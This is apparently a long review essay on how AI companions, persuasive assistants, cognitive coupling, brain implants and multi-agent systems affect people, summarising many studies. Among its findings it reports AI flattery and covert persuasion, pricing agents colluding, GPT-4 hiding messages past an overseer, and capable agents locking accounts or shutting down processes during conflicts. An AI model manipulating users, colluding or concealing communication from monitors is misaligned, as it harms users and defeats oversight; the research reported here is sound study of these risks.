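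At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had lost some appeal and the cold ones had gained some. Yet people with a warm version were on average 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, and this gap grew. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. When the study finished, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI.

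Attachment grew while enjoyment fell in 23% of participants, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person developed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 among those who also discussed emotional topics. The pattern is well short of addiction, and the warm versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health.

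The moderately warm version produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than the moderate version, so developers who made their models slightly friendlier would bring them closer to the level that produces the most attachment.

These were all British adults, and results from one country may not apply elsewhere. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) made a chatbot more human-like for users in several countries. Users in every country saw it as more human, but a design choice that raised trust or engagement in some countries could lower it in others.

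### Does memory make influence more precise?

An assistant that remembers its user could learn what they fear, whom they trust and which arguments have persuaded them before. It could then use this knowledge to influence them by choosing what to say and when. The more it helps, the more the user tells it, which would make later attempts at influence more precise.

So far this mechanism has weaker support than the other two. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group used an AI with memory of their earlier conversations, another used one with a profile from a long questionnaire, and the third used one with no information about them. All three groups came to feel closer to the AI at about the same rate. People using the two personalized versions didn't accept more bad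 suggestions, and at first they were less inclined to follow the AI's advice. In Kirk's trial, memory made people see the AI as slightly more of a friend but otherwise had little effect.

The rate at which people revealed personal details rose faster with the AI that had a memory, although they didn't report being more open with it. That fits the early part of the mechanism, but studies of persuasion disagree about the later part. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages matched to people's personalities were more convincing, and another in which tailoring an argument to the listener added little.

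Five days of memory are also a poor proxy for what a personal agent might know after reading someone's email for three years. Both trials used memory to give better advice, not to exploit anyone. They suggest that ordinary personalization does little harm in the short run, but a company that wanted to manipulate people might be able to use the same data to influence them more.

### Loneliness, relief and dependence

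*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, included Pattie Maes, who had argued for software agents in 1997. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

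On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and socializing less than those who spent less time, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start.

Fang and colleagues randomized only the voice and the topic, so this result doesn't establish that heavy use causes loneliness, though many people have taken it as evidence that it does. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and those who were having a lonely month may have talked more. Average use was also only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so we can't learn much from the trial about someone who spends hours with a companion.

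The randomized comparisons were less alarming. At equal amounts of use, people who used voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, though this advantage faded with longer use. Discussing personal topics made people slightly lonelier but less dependent. Heavy users were more dependent when they discussed impersonal topics than when they could choose their own, so people can apparently come to depend on an assistant without treating it as a friend.

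Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effects of AI flattery in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. People who discussed personal matters with a flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral AI. They spent just as much time with others, but their standard of comparison seems to have changed, because they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people around them.

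Companions can also make people feel better. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People felt less lonely both after single conversations and over a week. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) proposed that companions help mainly by making people feel heard. In another study from the review, students with a wellness companion reported better well-being after six weeks than students without one.

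Other comparisons were less favorable. In one study, texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion, although the human pairs had briefly met in person. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days of using the companion Replika with 21 days of word games in 183 participants and found that Replika had no overall effect on loneliness.

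*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that support from an AI was better than support from a person only for those who had chosen the AI. Trials that assign companions at random may therefore underestimate the benefit to willing users. But receiving support from the AI changed whom people preferred to confide in, even when they hadn't chosen it.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), the longest study, followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year. Those who used it more for companionship later had lower well-being, apparently because they had less contact with people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and users chose the companion themselves, so they may have turned to it because their lives were getting worse. Still, these results can all be true. A chatbot about as comforting as a stranger helps someone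 who would otherwise have talked to nobody that evening, but it could do harm if it replaces a call to a friend.

### One point or twenty-one

Besides flattering people's existing views, an assistant can change them, and in a direct contest AI did this better than elite human debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text for about 14 minutes and rate it again. Compared with small talk with a chatbot, AI moved ratings about 14 points further and the debaters moved them 8.3 points further. The debaters, four of them world champions, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research.

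The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. In a separate test with real money, AI raised an extra 21 pence per person for Save the Children from a £1 bonus, compared with an extra 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

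Participants in such experiments have agreed to hear an argument, which users of an assistant seldom do. Velez and colleagues therefore built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 Americans to use it in ordinary ways. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This continued for eight weeks, while another group used a normal chatbot and afterwards had one openly persuasive conversation with it.

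The covert campaign would have changed the outcome of a vote on basic income by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 21 points for the open conversation. When opinion was measured on a finer scale, the covert campaign had a detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

Velez and colleagues stress that the chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users in the covert group never saw it come up, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy. But their figures suggest that the weakness of the remarks mattered more than their rarity. The campaign delivered its intended argument to about half of the group, which would halve the average effect. Among the people it reached, the estimated effect was 0.068, only about a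 fifth of what the open conversation achieved. A passing remark of about 54 words is a much weaker argument than a whole conversation, and people who were likely to hear more such remarks didn't change their minds more.

The 21 points were also measured right after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21 points faded in the same proportion, about 3 would remain. The covert effect would probably fade too, but an assistant in daily use could keep renewing it.

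The contrast suggests that secretly campaigning through an assistant people use daily is not worthwhile for a company. Users of the covert chatbot found it more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, and outsiders could detect the campaign by sending the chatbot test questions. Still, a shift of 1 point could decide a close election, and a company could argue more forcefully than Velez and colleagues did, though this would increase the risk of discovery.

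The risk is probably higher when people seek advice unprompted. They rarely ask how to vote: the question came up in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week before the 2026 midterms, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Velez and colleagues. But people do ask what to buy, whether a symptom is serious and whether to leave a partner, and an assistant could steer those choices without having to raise the subject. An advertising company such as Meta would have a commercial reason to try this with its personal agent. Neither study tested this kind of influence.

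Flattery also works in conversations that users start, often long ones about something that matters to them. The covert campaign made people like their chatbot less, but flattery tends to make them like it more, so a company that stopped flattering users might lose customers.

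## What can go wrong when AI becomes part of how a person thinks?

In cyborg coupling, the model's errors and its maker's influence can reach people while they are still making up their minds. When a chatbot flatters its user, the user can still scroll back and see who said what, because the two take turns. An economist who writes half of each sentence and lets a model finish it has no such record, and by the end of the paragraph may not know whether they believed its conclusion before the model suggested it.

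### Otto's notebook

Long before chatbots could hold a conversation, philosophers were asking where a person's thinking stops. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, started with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to picture a shape turned by 90 degrees, but only about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen by pressing a button, so they often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits. If a brain implant turned the shape instead, it would seem natural to call that part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to treat the button differently only because it is outside the skull.

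In their best-known example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. On their view, if he had written "51st Street" by mistake, his belief would have been different even though his brain was the same.

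One objection is that Otto could lose the notebook, but Inga could also lose her memory. Another is that Inga's brain has a much faster connection to her memory than Otto has to his notebook. Clark and Chalmers replied with a third museum-goer, Lucy, who still knows where the museum is even though her memory has only a slow link to the rest of her brain. If they are right, something doesn't need a fast connection to be part of a mind.

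They didn't think everything a person looks up is part of that person's mind. They listed four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case, though they weren't sure the fourth was necessary.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The person rarely acts without consulting it | Yes | For heavy users, on some subjects |
| It is easily available | Yes | Yes, while the service works and the user can pay |
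| The person automatically accepts what it contains | Yes | Only if the user is careless |
| The person accepted the information earlier, which is why it is there | Yes | Rarely, since most answers are new to the user |

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of these tests unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. That description now fits many chatbot users fairly well.

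Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that people shouldn't automatically accept a language model's answers, because models often sound confident when they are wrong. A person who uses a model well therefore consults it as they would a reference book. By the third test, a person who believes all its answers comes closer to having it as part of their mind, so passing the test doesn't show that the arrangement is good for anyone. Margondai and colleagues prefer Hernández-Orallo and Vold's term "AI extender", which doesn't require automatic trust. Unlike a notebook, an extender adapts to its user. The user could lose the ability it extends, become dependent on it or be open to manipulation through it.

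Clark is fairly optimistic. In an interview quoted by Downes, he expected that we would "routinely extend our minds" with more personalized AI. In a 2025 article on generative AI, he mentioned evidence that human Go players made more original moves after AI had beaten the best of them. He also called for "extended cognitive hygiene", which *Doom Researching* (2026) explains as habits for making sure that outside help improves a person's thinking instead of degrading it. A researcher can have a model find a reference and still use their own judgment, but they give up that judgment if they ask the model which questions matter.

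Chalmers has been more doubtful. He said in a 2024 talk that social AI systems will "decreasingly extend the mind" as they become more like agents, according to Robophilosophy's *Keynote by David Chalmers*. Otto's notebook, by contrast, never takes the initiative. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) faced a similar issue in *ChatGPT, extended*, when they connected a language model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications and asked whether the database had become part of the model's own system. They concluded that it hadn't, partly because a separate program decided when to look things up, whereas Otto opens his notebook himself. By the same reasoning, a personal agent such as Muse, which makes unrequested suggestions, is more like a colleague than a memory. The form of interaction closest to Otto's notebook is a model completing a person's sentences.

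### Steering a text predictor

Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus proposed using this form deliberately in *Cyborgism* (2023), an essay on how to speed up alignment research. They worked with *base models*, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to behave as assistants. A base model has no stable aim of its own and will continue whatever text it is given, whether a physics paper or a conspiracy theory.

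In their method, a person writes an opening and the model produces several continuations. The person picks one, edits it, or returns to an earlier point and tries another branch. Loom, a program by janus, displays the branches as a tree. The person sets the goals and keeps track of where the argument is going, while the model quickly produces a wide range of ideas.

Kees and janus argued that this method is safer because it makes researchers faster without creating an agent. Some AI companies hoped to hand alignment research to AI systems, but research requires being able to pursue a goal through many setbacks. Kees and janus worried that training a model to do that would create the kind of system that alignment researchers were trying to make safe. They wanted to leave the goals to people, who already have them.

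Each choice gives the person only a little control over the text. Choosing one of eight continuations conveys three bits of information, since 2³ = 8. Written English carries about one bit per letter, so a 30-word continuation contains perhaps 150 bits, of which the person has supplied roughly 2%. But after 100 choices, the person has selected one of 2³⁰⁰ paths, which is enough to take the text almost anywhere the model's suggestions lead. They can include something the model never suggests only if they think of it and write it themselves.

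AI writing suggestions that favor one side of an issue can shift the opinions of the people who use them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favor one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterward. Most of them hadn't noticed the bias. In later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warning people about the bias didn't prevent the shift.

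By contrast, the covert chatbot in the study by Velez and colleagues hardly changed anyone's mind in eight weeks. This may be because its users only read the chatbot's opinion, while people using the writing assistant presented the opinion as their own. But Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions right after the writing, so the effect could have faded later. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) discusses the term "midtention" for cases like this, in which the model helps form the person's intention as well as carry it out.

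Kees and janus anticipated the main objection, that their proposal could also speed up work on more powerful AI. A tool that helps someone think about alignment will usually help them think about training larger models too. Kees and janus hoped alignment research would benefit more, because its researchers were still looking for basic concepts and needed open-ended thinking, while other AI research could advance through fairly standard engineering.

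That hope was reasonable in 2023, but a good research tool is hard to restrict to one field. Developers have since trained models to pursue goals anyway, so the method no longer avoids creating agents. It could still keep some researchers in charge of their own work, but only while the field's cyborg period lasts. *TasteVal* suggests that models are already becoming better than experts at choosing some AI experiments.

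### Fast loops and weak checks

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) compares human-AI pairs by how capable the AI is, how much the person and the AI exchange, and how well the person can control the result through feedback. It describes three classes of pair.

In an *instrumental hybrid*, such as a person with a robot vacuum cleaner, the person makes the decisions and can manage only a limited number of machines. In a *cooperative hybrid*, such as a person working with a language model on a report, the person and the machine stay distinct and need overlapping goals. In an *integrated hybrid*, perception, control and decisions are spread across the person and the machine. These hybrids include very close work with a language model and, in future, brain implants. Solé and colleagues call integrated hybrids both the most scalable and the most fragile form.

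Both properties come from the same feedback loop. When person and AI respond to each other quickly, corrections and mistakes both spread quickly through the whole system. Solé and colleagues think the loop can go wrong because of cognitive impairment, emotional trouble, isolation, or attachment to an AI that constantly approves. They call the result a "humanbot", in which feedback amplifies errors, dependence or delusions, and they stress that this can happen to intelligent people.

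A small drop in how much of an error a person corrects can make the error grow instead of shrink. Suppose, as an invented example, that in each exchange the model enlarges an error in the person's thinking by 20%, and the person then corrects a quarter of it. The error is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 each time, so after 20 exchanges 12% of it is left. If the person corrects only a tenth, the multiplier is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and after 20 exchanges the error is 4.7 times its original size. The error grows whenever the person corrects less than one sixth of it. Closer coupling between person and model doesn't change that threshold, but it can fit the 20 exchanges into an hour instead of a month.

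A person could easily miss the change, because an error that shrinks by 10% after one exchange probably feels the same as one that grows by 8%. They also have to judge the problem with the same mind that has stopped correcting it. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave risky conversations more approval than average, which suggests that people in such a loop often enjoy it. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) uses the idea of the extended mind to describe some cases of "AI psychosis" as distributed delusions, which would mean that the false belief depends on both the person and the chatbot. If so, treating the person or fixing the chatbot might alone be enough to weaken the belief.

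Solé and colleagues placed each system on their map by judgment rather than measurement, and the map's axes have no units. Their claim about fragility is a plausible hypothesis, but nobody has compared how often integrated and cooperative human-AI pairs fail.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that safety must come from designing the person and AI to regulate each other, not from constraining the AI as an outside system. They think that when the AI changes how a person thinks about a task, the person can't take back control in the way Parasuraman's levels of automation assume. For example, a manager who reads an assistant's summary of the day's email can't dispute the omission of a message they never knew about. The paper borrows the term "System 0" for this filtering, which happens before a person starts to think.

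This is a gap in ordinary oversight, but outside constraints are still useful. An agent without the password to a bank account can't empty it, however much it has influenced the account's owner. The proposed remedies are mostly familiar, such as showing sources, expressing uncertainty and prompting people to check when the stakes are high.

Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested their framework. They suggest measuring mutual information, which is how much knowing the AI's decisions helps to predict the person's. It would be high if the person copied the AI, but also if a flattering AI copied the person, or if both got the right answer. They also suggest measuring how far people depart from the AI's advice. This would be more informative if researchers planted some bad advice and counted how often people rejected it.

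### What people forget how to do

People can correct a model's errors only if they have the skill to recognize them. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such skills, which people learn through practice, from basic abilities such as working memory. Cash and colleagues expect that people who hand the practice to AI will lose these skills or never acquire them. They are less sure that AI would erode basic abilities. Brain-training research has generally found that practice improves performance on the practiced task but doesn't broadly improve basic abilities, and they infer that these abilities may also be hard to damage. But they consider this an open question, especially for long-term use of AI and for young children.

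The best evidence on learning comes from experiments. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high school students in Turkey mathematics problems to practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A third group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, did 127% better in practice and about as well on the exam as the group without AI. The hints prevented the harm but didn't leave students better at mathematics.

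Adults at work show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% without one, and they didn't finish significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who had it write the code. Cash and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people researched a topic with either an AI or Google and then advised a friend without help. The AI users spent less time learning, learned less, and gave shorter, less helpful advice.

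These studies tested people who were still learning. For experts, the best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the doctor's screen. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they used the AI for only some patients, and the rate among the 648 they examined without it was 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5).

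The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the study is weak evidence that the doctors lost skill. Margondai and colleagues point out that only 19 doctors took part, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they had, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly.

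Another reason for doubt is that when the doctors did use the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is still less than before it was introduced. Either their skills had declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and become less attentive, which would probably be easier to reverse.

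The evidence on critical thinking is weaker still. In one survey that Margondai and colleagues describe, 319 office workers reported 936 uses of generative AI, and those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. But these workers may have relied on the AI for tasks that needed little thought. In an experiment with 54 people, 83% of those who wrote an essay with a language model couldn't quote accurately from it minutes later. Other researchers have since criticized the experiment's analysis, and people can think carefully about an essay without memorizing it.

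Earlier technologies mostly didn't do the damage people feared. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Another review, of 57 studies with over 400,000 older adults, found less cognitive impairment among those who used more technology, although cognitive decline may also cause people to use less of it. These findings may not apply to language models, because a language model can compose the argument itself, while a calculator leaves its user to decide what to calculate.

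Aviation may be a better guide. Automation left pilots' manual skills mostly intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, work out what had failed and decide what to do next. A person would need those skills to supervise an AI.

### What brain implants can do

An implant could physically connect a person more closely to AI. A *brain-computer interface* records electrical activity from the brain, and a program learns which patterns go with which intended movements or speech sounds. For speech, a language model then picks the words that best fit both the signals and the sentence so far.

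Current implants restore abilities that people have lost. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes a man with the nerve disease ALS who regained the ability to converse. A computer used signals from 256 implanted electrodes to identify his words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and it got 97.5% of them right. He communicated at about 32 words a minute, which is about a fifth of the speed of ordinary speech.

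Neuralink put its first brain implant in a person in January 2024. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed below the shoulders, uses it to move a cursor and play games. Most of its electrode threads slipped out of place within weeks, but engineers restored his control by changing the software. Neuralink said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Its competitor Synchron had implanted ten people with a device that reaches the brain through a blood vessel. Paradromics and Precision Neuroscience in the United States and several Chinese companies are also developing implants.

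A review of trials of implanted brain-computer interfaces up to 2023 counted only 67 participants in 25 years. The number has grown much faster since then, but by late 2026 the number of people with a long-term implant is probably still in the hundreds. Nearly all of them have severe paralysis, and no implant has yet made a healthy person better at reasoning. Solé and colleagues still describe brain-computer interfaces as "prospective" members of their integrated class.

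### Does merging keep people relevant?

Some of the people paying for this research have a larger aim. Musk has argued since 2017 that people will have to merge with machines to avoid becoming irrelevant. He thinks the main obstacle is bandwidth, because people type far more slowly than computers exchange data, and that a direct link to the brain would let people keep up.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a different argument in *The Merge* (2017). He expected conflict if people and a more capable AI were separate species that wanted the same things, and thought merging was probably the best outcome for people. He thought the merge had already begun, since phones and social media affect what people do and feel. It might involve electrodes, he wrote, or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. He has since co-founded Merge Labs, which raised about $250 million in January 2026 from investors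 including OpenAI. The company hopes to connect with brain cells through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes.

Musk's argument depends on how much information people have to send. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister estimated that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. English contains about one bit per letter, because context makes most letters easy to guess, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister got similar figures for blindfolded Rubik's cube solvers and professional video game players. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly all of that information before a person acts.

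If that is right, a healthy person's hands and voice are already about as fast as their thinking. Zheng and Meister suggested that Musk could use a telephone instead of an implant. Neuralink's own figures fit their estimate fairly well. Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second in a cursor test, while the company's engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Calculated the same way as the typist's rate, the speech implant's rate is about 2.7 bits per second. Implants can bring a paralyzed person closer to the usual limit, but there is no evidence yet that they can take anyone far past it.

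Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, also neuroscientists, disputed the estimate, replying that the brain handles far more than 10 bits per second when it controls the body, such as when it keeps someone upright on rough ground. They are probably right about the brain as a whole, but the signals that control balance aren't much use for directing an AI. A better argument for Musk is that a few bits can achieve more when the listener knows the speaker well. An assistant that remembers a user's habits could carry out a complex order from two words. But that improvement comes from the assistant's memory, and the user can get it by typing.

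More bandwidth also wouldn't have kept people necessary in the fields where AI has already overtaken them. Correspondence chess players had plenty of time to give the engine their ideas, but eventually they knew nothing that would improve its play. Anthropic's engineers can't keep up with what their agents write, and an implant that sent commands instantly wouldn't change that. It would have to help them understand more, which nobody has shown an implant can do.

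### Who controls the coupled system?

Altman's argument, which doesn't depend on bandwidth, assumes that a merged person and AI would have the same interests. But a person can share an AI's abilities without having any say over its goals. A company trains the model, decides what it will refuse to do and can replace it overnight. This control already affects people who use AI without an implant. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers within days because so many users objected.

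Clark and Chalmers thought that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies this idea to chatbots, arguing that if a model is part of how someone thinks, restricting the model restricts the conditions under which they think, and may infringe their "cognitive liberty", the right to control their own mental processes. It also argues that users can often tell better than companies whether a chatbot extends their thinking or has made them dependent.

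That is often true, but not in the most dangerous cases. A person in a delusional spiral will probably say that the chatbot has helped them see clearly. By this standard, a company that makes the model stop agreeing with them is interfering with their thinking, but it should do so anyway. The same power, however, would let a company discourage criticism of its products, and users might struggle to tell the two kinds of change apart. A partial safeguard would be to require companies to announce changes to how a model advises people and to let outsiders test those changes.

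Implants make this dependence harder to escape, since changing suppliers may require brain surgery. Over 350 people had received artificial retinas from Second Sight when it ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting the implants. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) describes a woman whose implant shut down while she was changing trains in the New York subway. Some American states now protect the brain data that such devices collect, but these privacy laws don't oblige anyone to keep the devices working.

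People who use AI without an implant have more options. They can run an open model on their own computer, where no company can alter or withdraw it, and they own it the way Otto owns his notebook. Its developer still chose the training data, so its suggestions may be biased in ways the user doesn't notice. To check for this, the user could compare its suggestions with those of another developer's model, or write the first draft alone and see what the model changes.

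## What can go wrong when many agents act for people?

When a person's agent books dinner, the restaurant may have an agent too, and the two can settle the time, the deposit and the cancellation fee. The person may read nothing until the bill arrives, whereas someone who checks one model's suggestions against another's at least reads both. Personal agents such as Muse and Dots make such dealings likely, and the delivery company DoorDash already has a tool that lets several people's agents add food to one group order.

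Economists including Shahidi and Rusak expect agents to make it cheaper to find out what people want, enforce contracts and verify identities. But having many agents act for people also creates risks that don't depend on any agent making a mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. The user is better off, but if everyone's assistant did this, hardly anyone could book a table. Testing a single assistant wouldn't reveal the problem, and Hammond and colleagues point out that developers test their systems in isolation.

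Agents can also react to each other faster than people can follow. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes how two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon responded to each other in 2011 until a biology textbook was listed at about $23.7 million. That did no harm, and the programs were very simple. Today's agents are much smarter, but many run on the same few models, so they may all misjudge something at once.

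### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this by training one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only 2. Each convention works well as long as every driver follows it. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which was already old, and they couldn't agree on a side beforehand. Hammond and colleagues expect better models to miscoordinate less, except when there is no time to communicate.

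In a *conflict*, agents with different goals end up with one outcome when another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Suppose five companies' agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish they leave double every month up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, they can fish forever. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and they empty the lake in the third. The GovSim benchmark, by Piatti and colleagues, put 15 language models in charge of shared resources such as a lake or a pasture. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Making each agent loyal to its own company doesn't solve this problem, because each company wants more fish.

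*Collusion* is cooperation between agents when people want them to compete. German gas stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Their margins then rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations, and by 9% across all areas with competition, according to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite. The algorithms probably learned that cutting prices was unprofitable, because a competing station would quickly match the cut. In an experiment that Baronchelli describes, agents built on language models also learned to keep prices high without communicating. Harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how high the prices went.

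Collusion could also defeat some safety measures. For example, having one agent review another's work fails if the two collude. In a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 could hide a message in ordinary text and get it past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. The models were instructed to hide messages, so the study doesn't show whether they would do so on their own. Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as AI improves.

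Large numbers of agents can act together in ways nobody planned. Roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents did so in an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to estimates reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026).

### One agent each, or one for everyone?

Friends ordering dinner could each send an agent or share one. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) compared these arrangements in *Worse Together*, using five leading models and 77 scenarios. Simulated users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a deadline for a software release. The group did worse with separate agents in all four settings. When the separate agents couldn't message each other, they failed completely in two of them. In the group orders and bookings, a single agent fulfilled a given user's request about twice as often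 as separate agents did.

Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode each other's actions or made unsupported claims about other people. The remedies resembled those a human group might try, and what worked depended on the setting. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents share a budget. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with food orders.

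A shared agent works well for friends, but a buyer and a seller have opposing interests and would have reason to distrust it. Whoever ran a shared agent for a whole market would also have a lot of power over everyone in it.

Separate agents work better when the task splits into separate parts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that current agents cooperate well when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but have more trouble with equals that have their own goals. 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026) summarizes the experiments, including one in which 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. They found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21 with about a quarter as much output.

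That comparison makes the group look better than it should, because the group had searched more of the code. In the code that both searched, they needed about the same amount of output to find each flaw. But only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so a company that wanted to find as many as possible would have reason to use both methods.

The groups did worse when each agent held a different piece of the information they needed. Even the best groups chose the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information. Making the agents more skeptical led them to dismiss correct objections, while making them more open left them easier to manipulate. When agents had conflicting goals, more capable ones sometimes locked accounts or shut down processes before working out what was causing the conflict, so an agent's skill at acting can apparently improve faster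 than its judgment about when to act.

### Agents that bargain for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people lose out if someone else has a better agent. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each of them an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

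Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of these, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time.

| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed | About 2 more per person |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
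| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness of the deals (4 is fair to both sides) | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

The average price was about $20, so people with the weaker agent lost around 12% or 13% on each deal. The gap was sometimes much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

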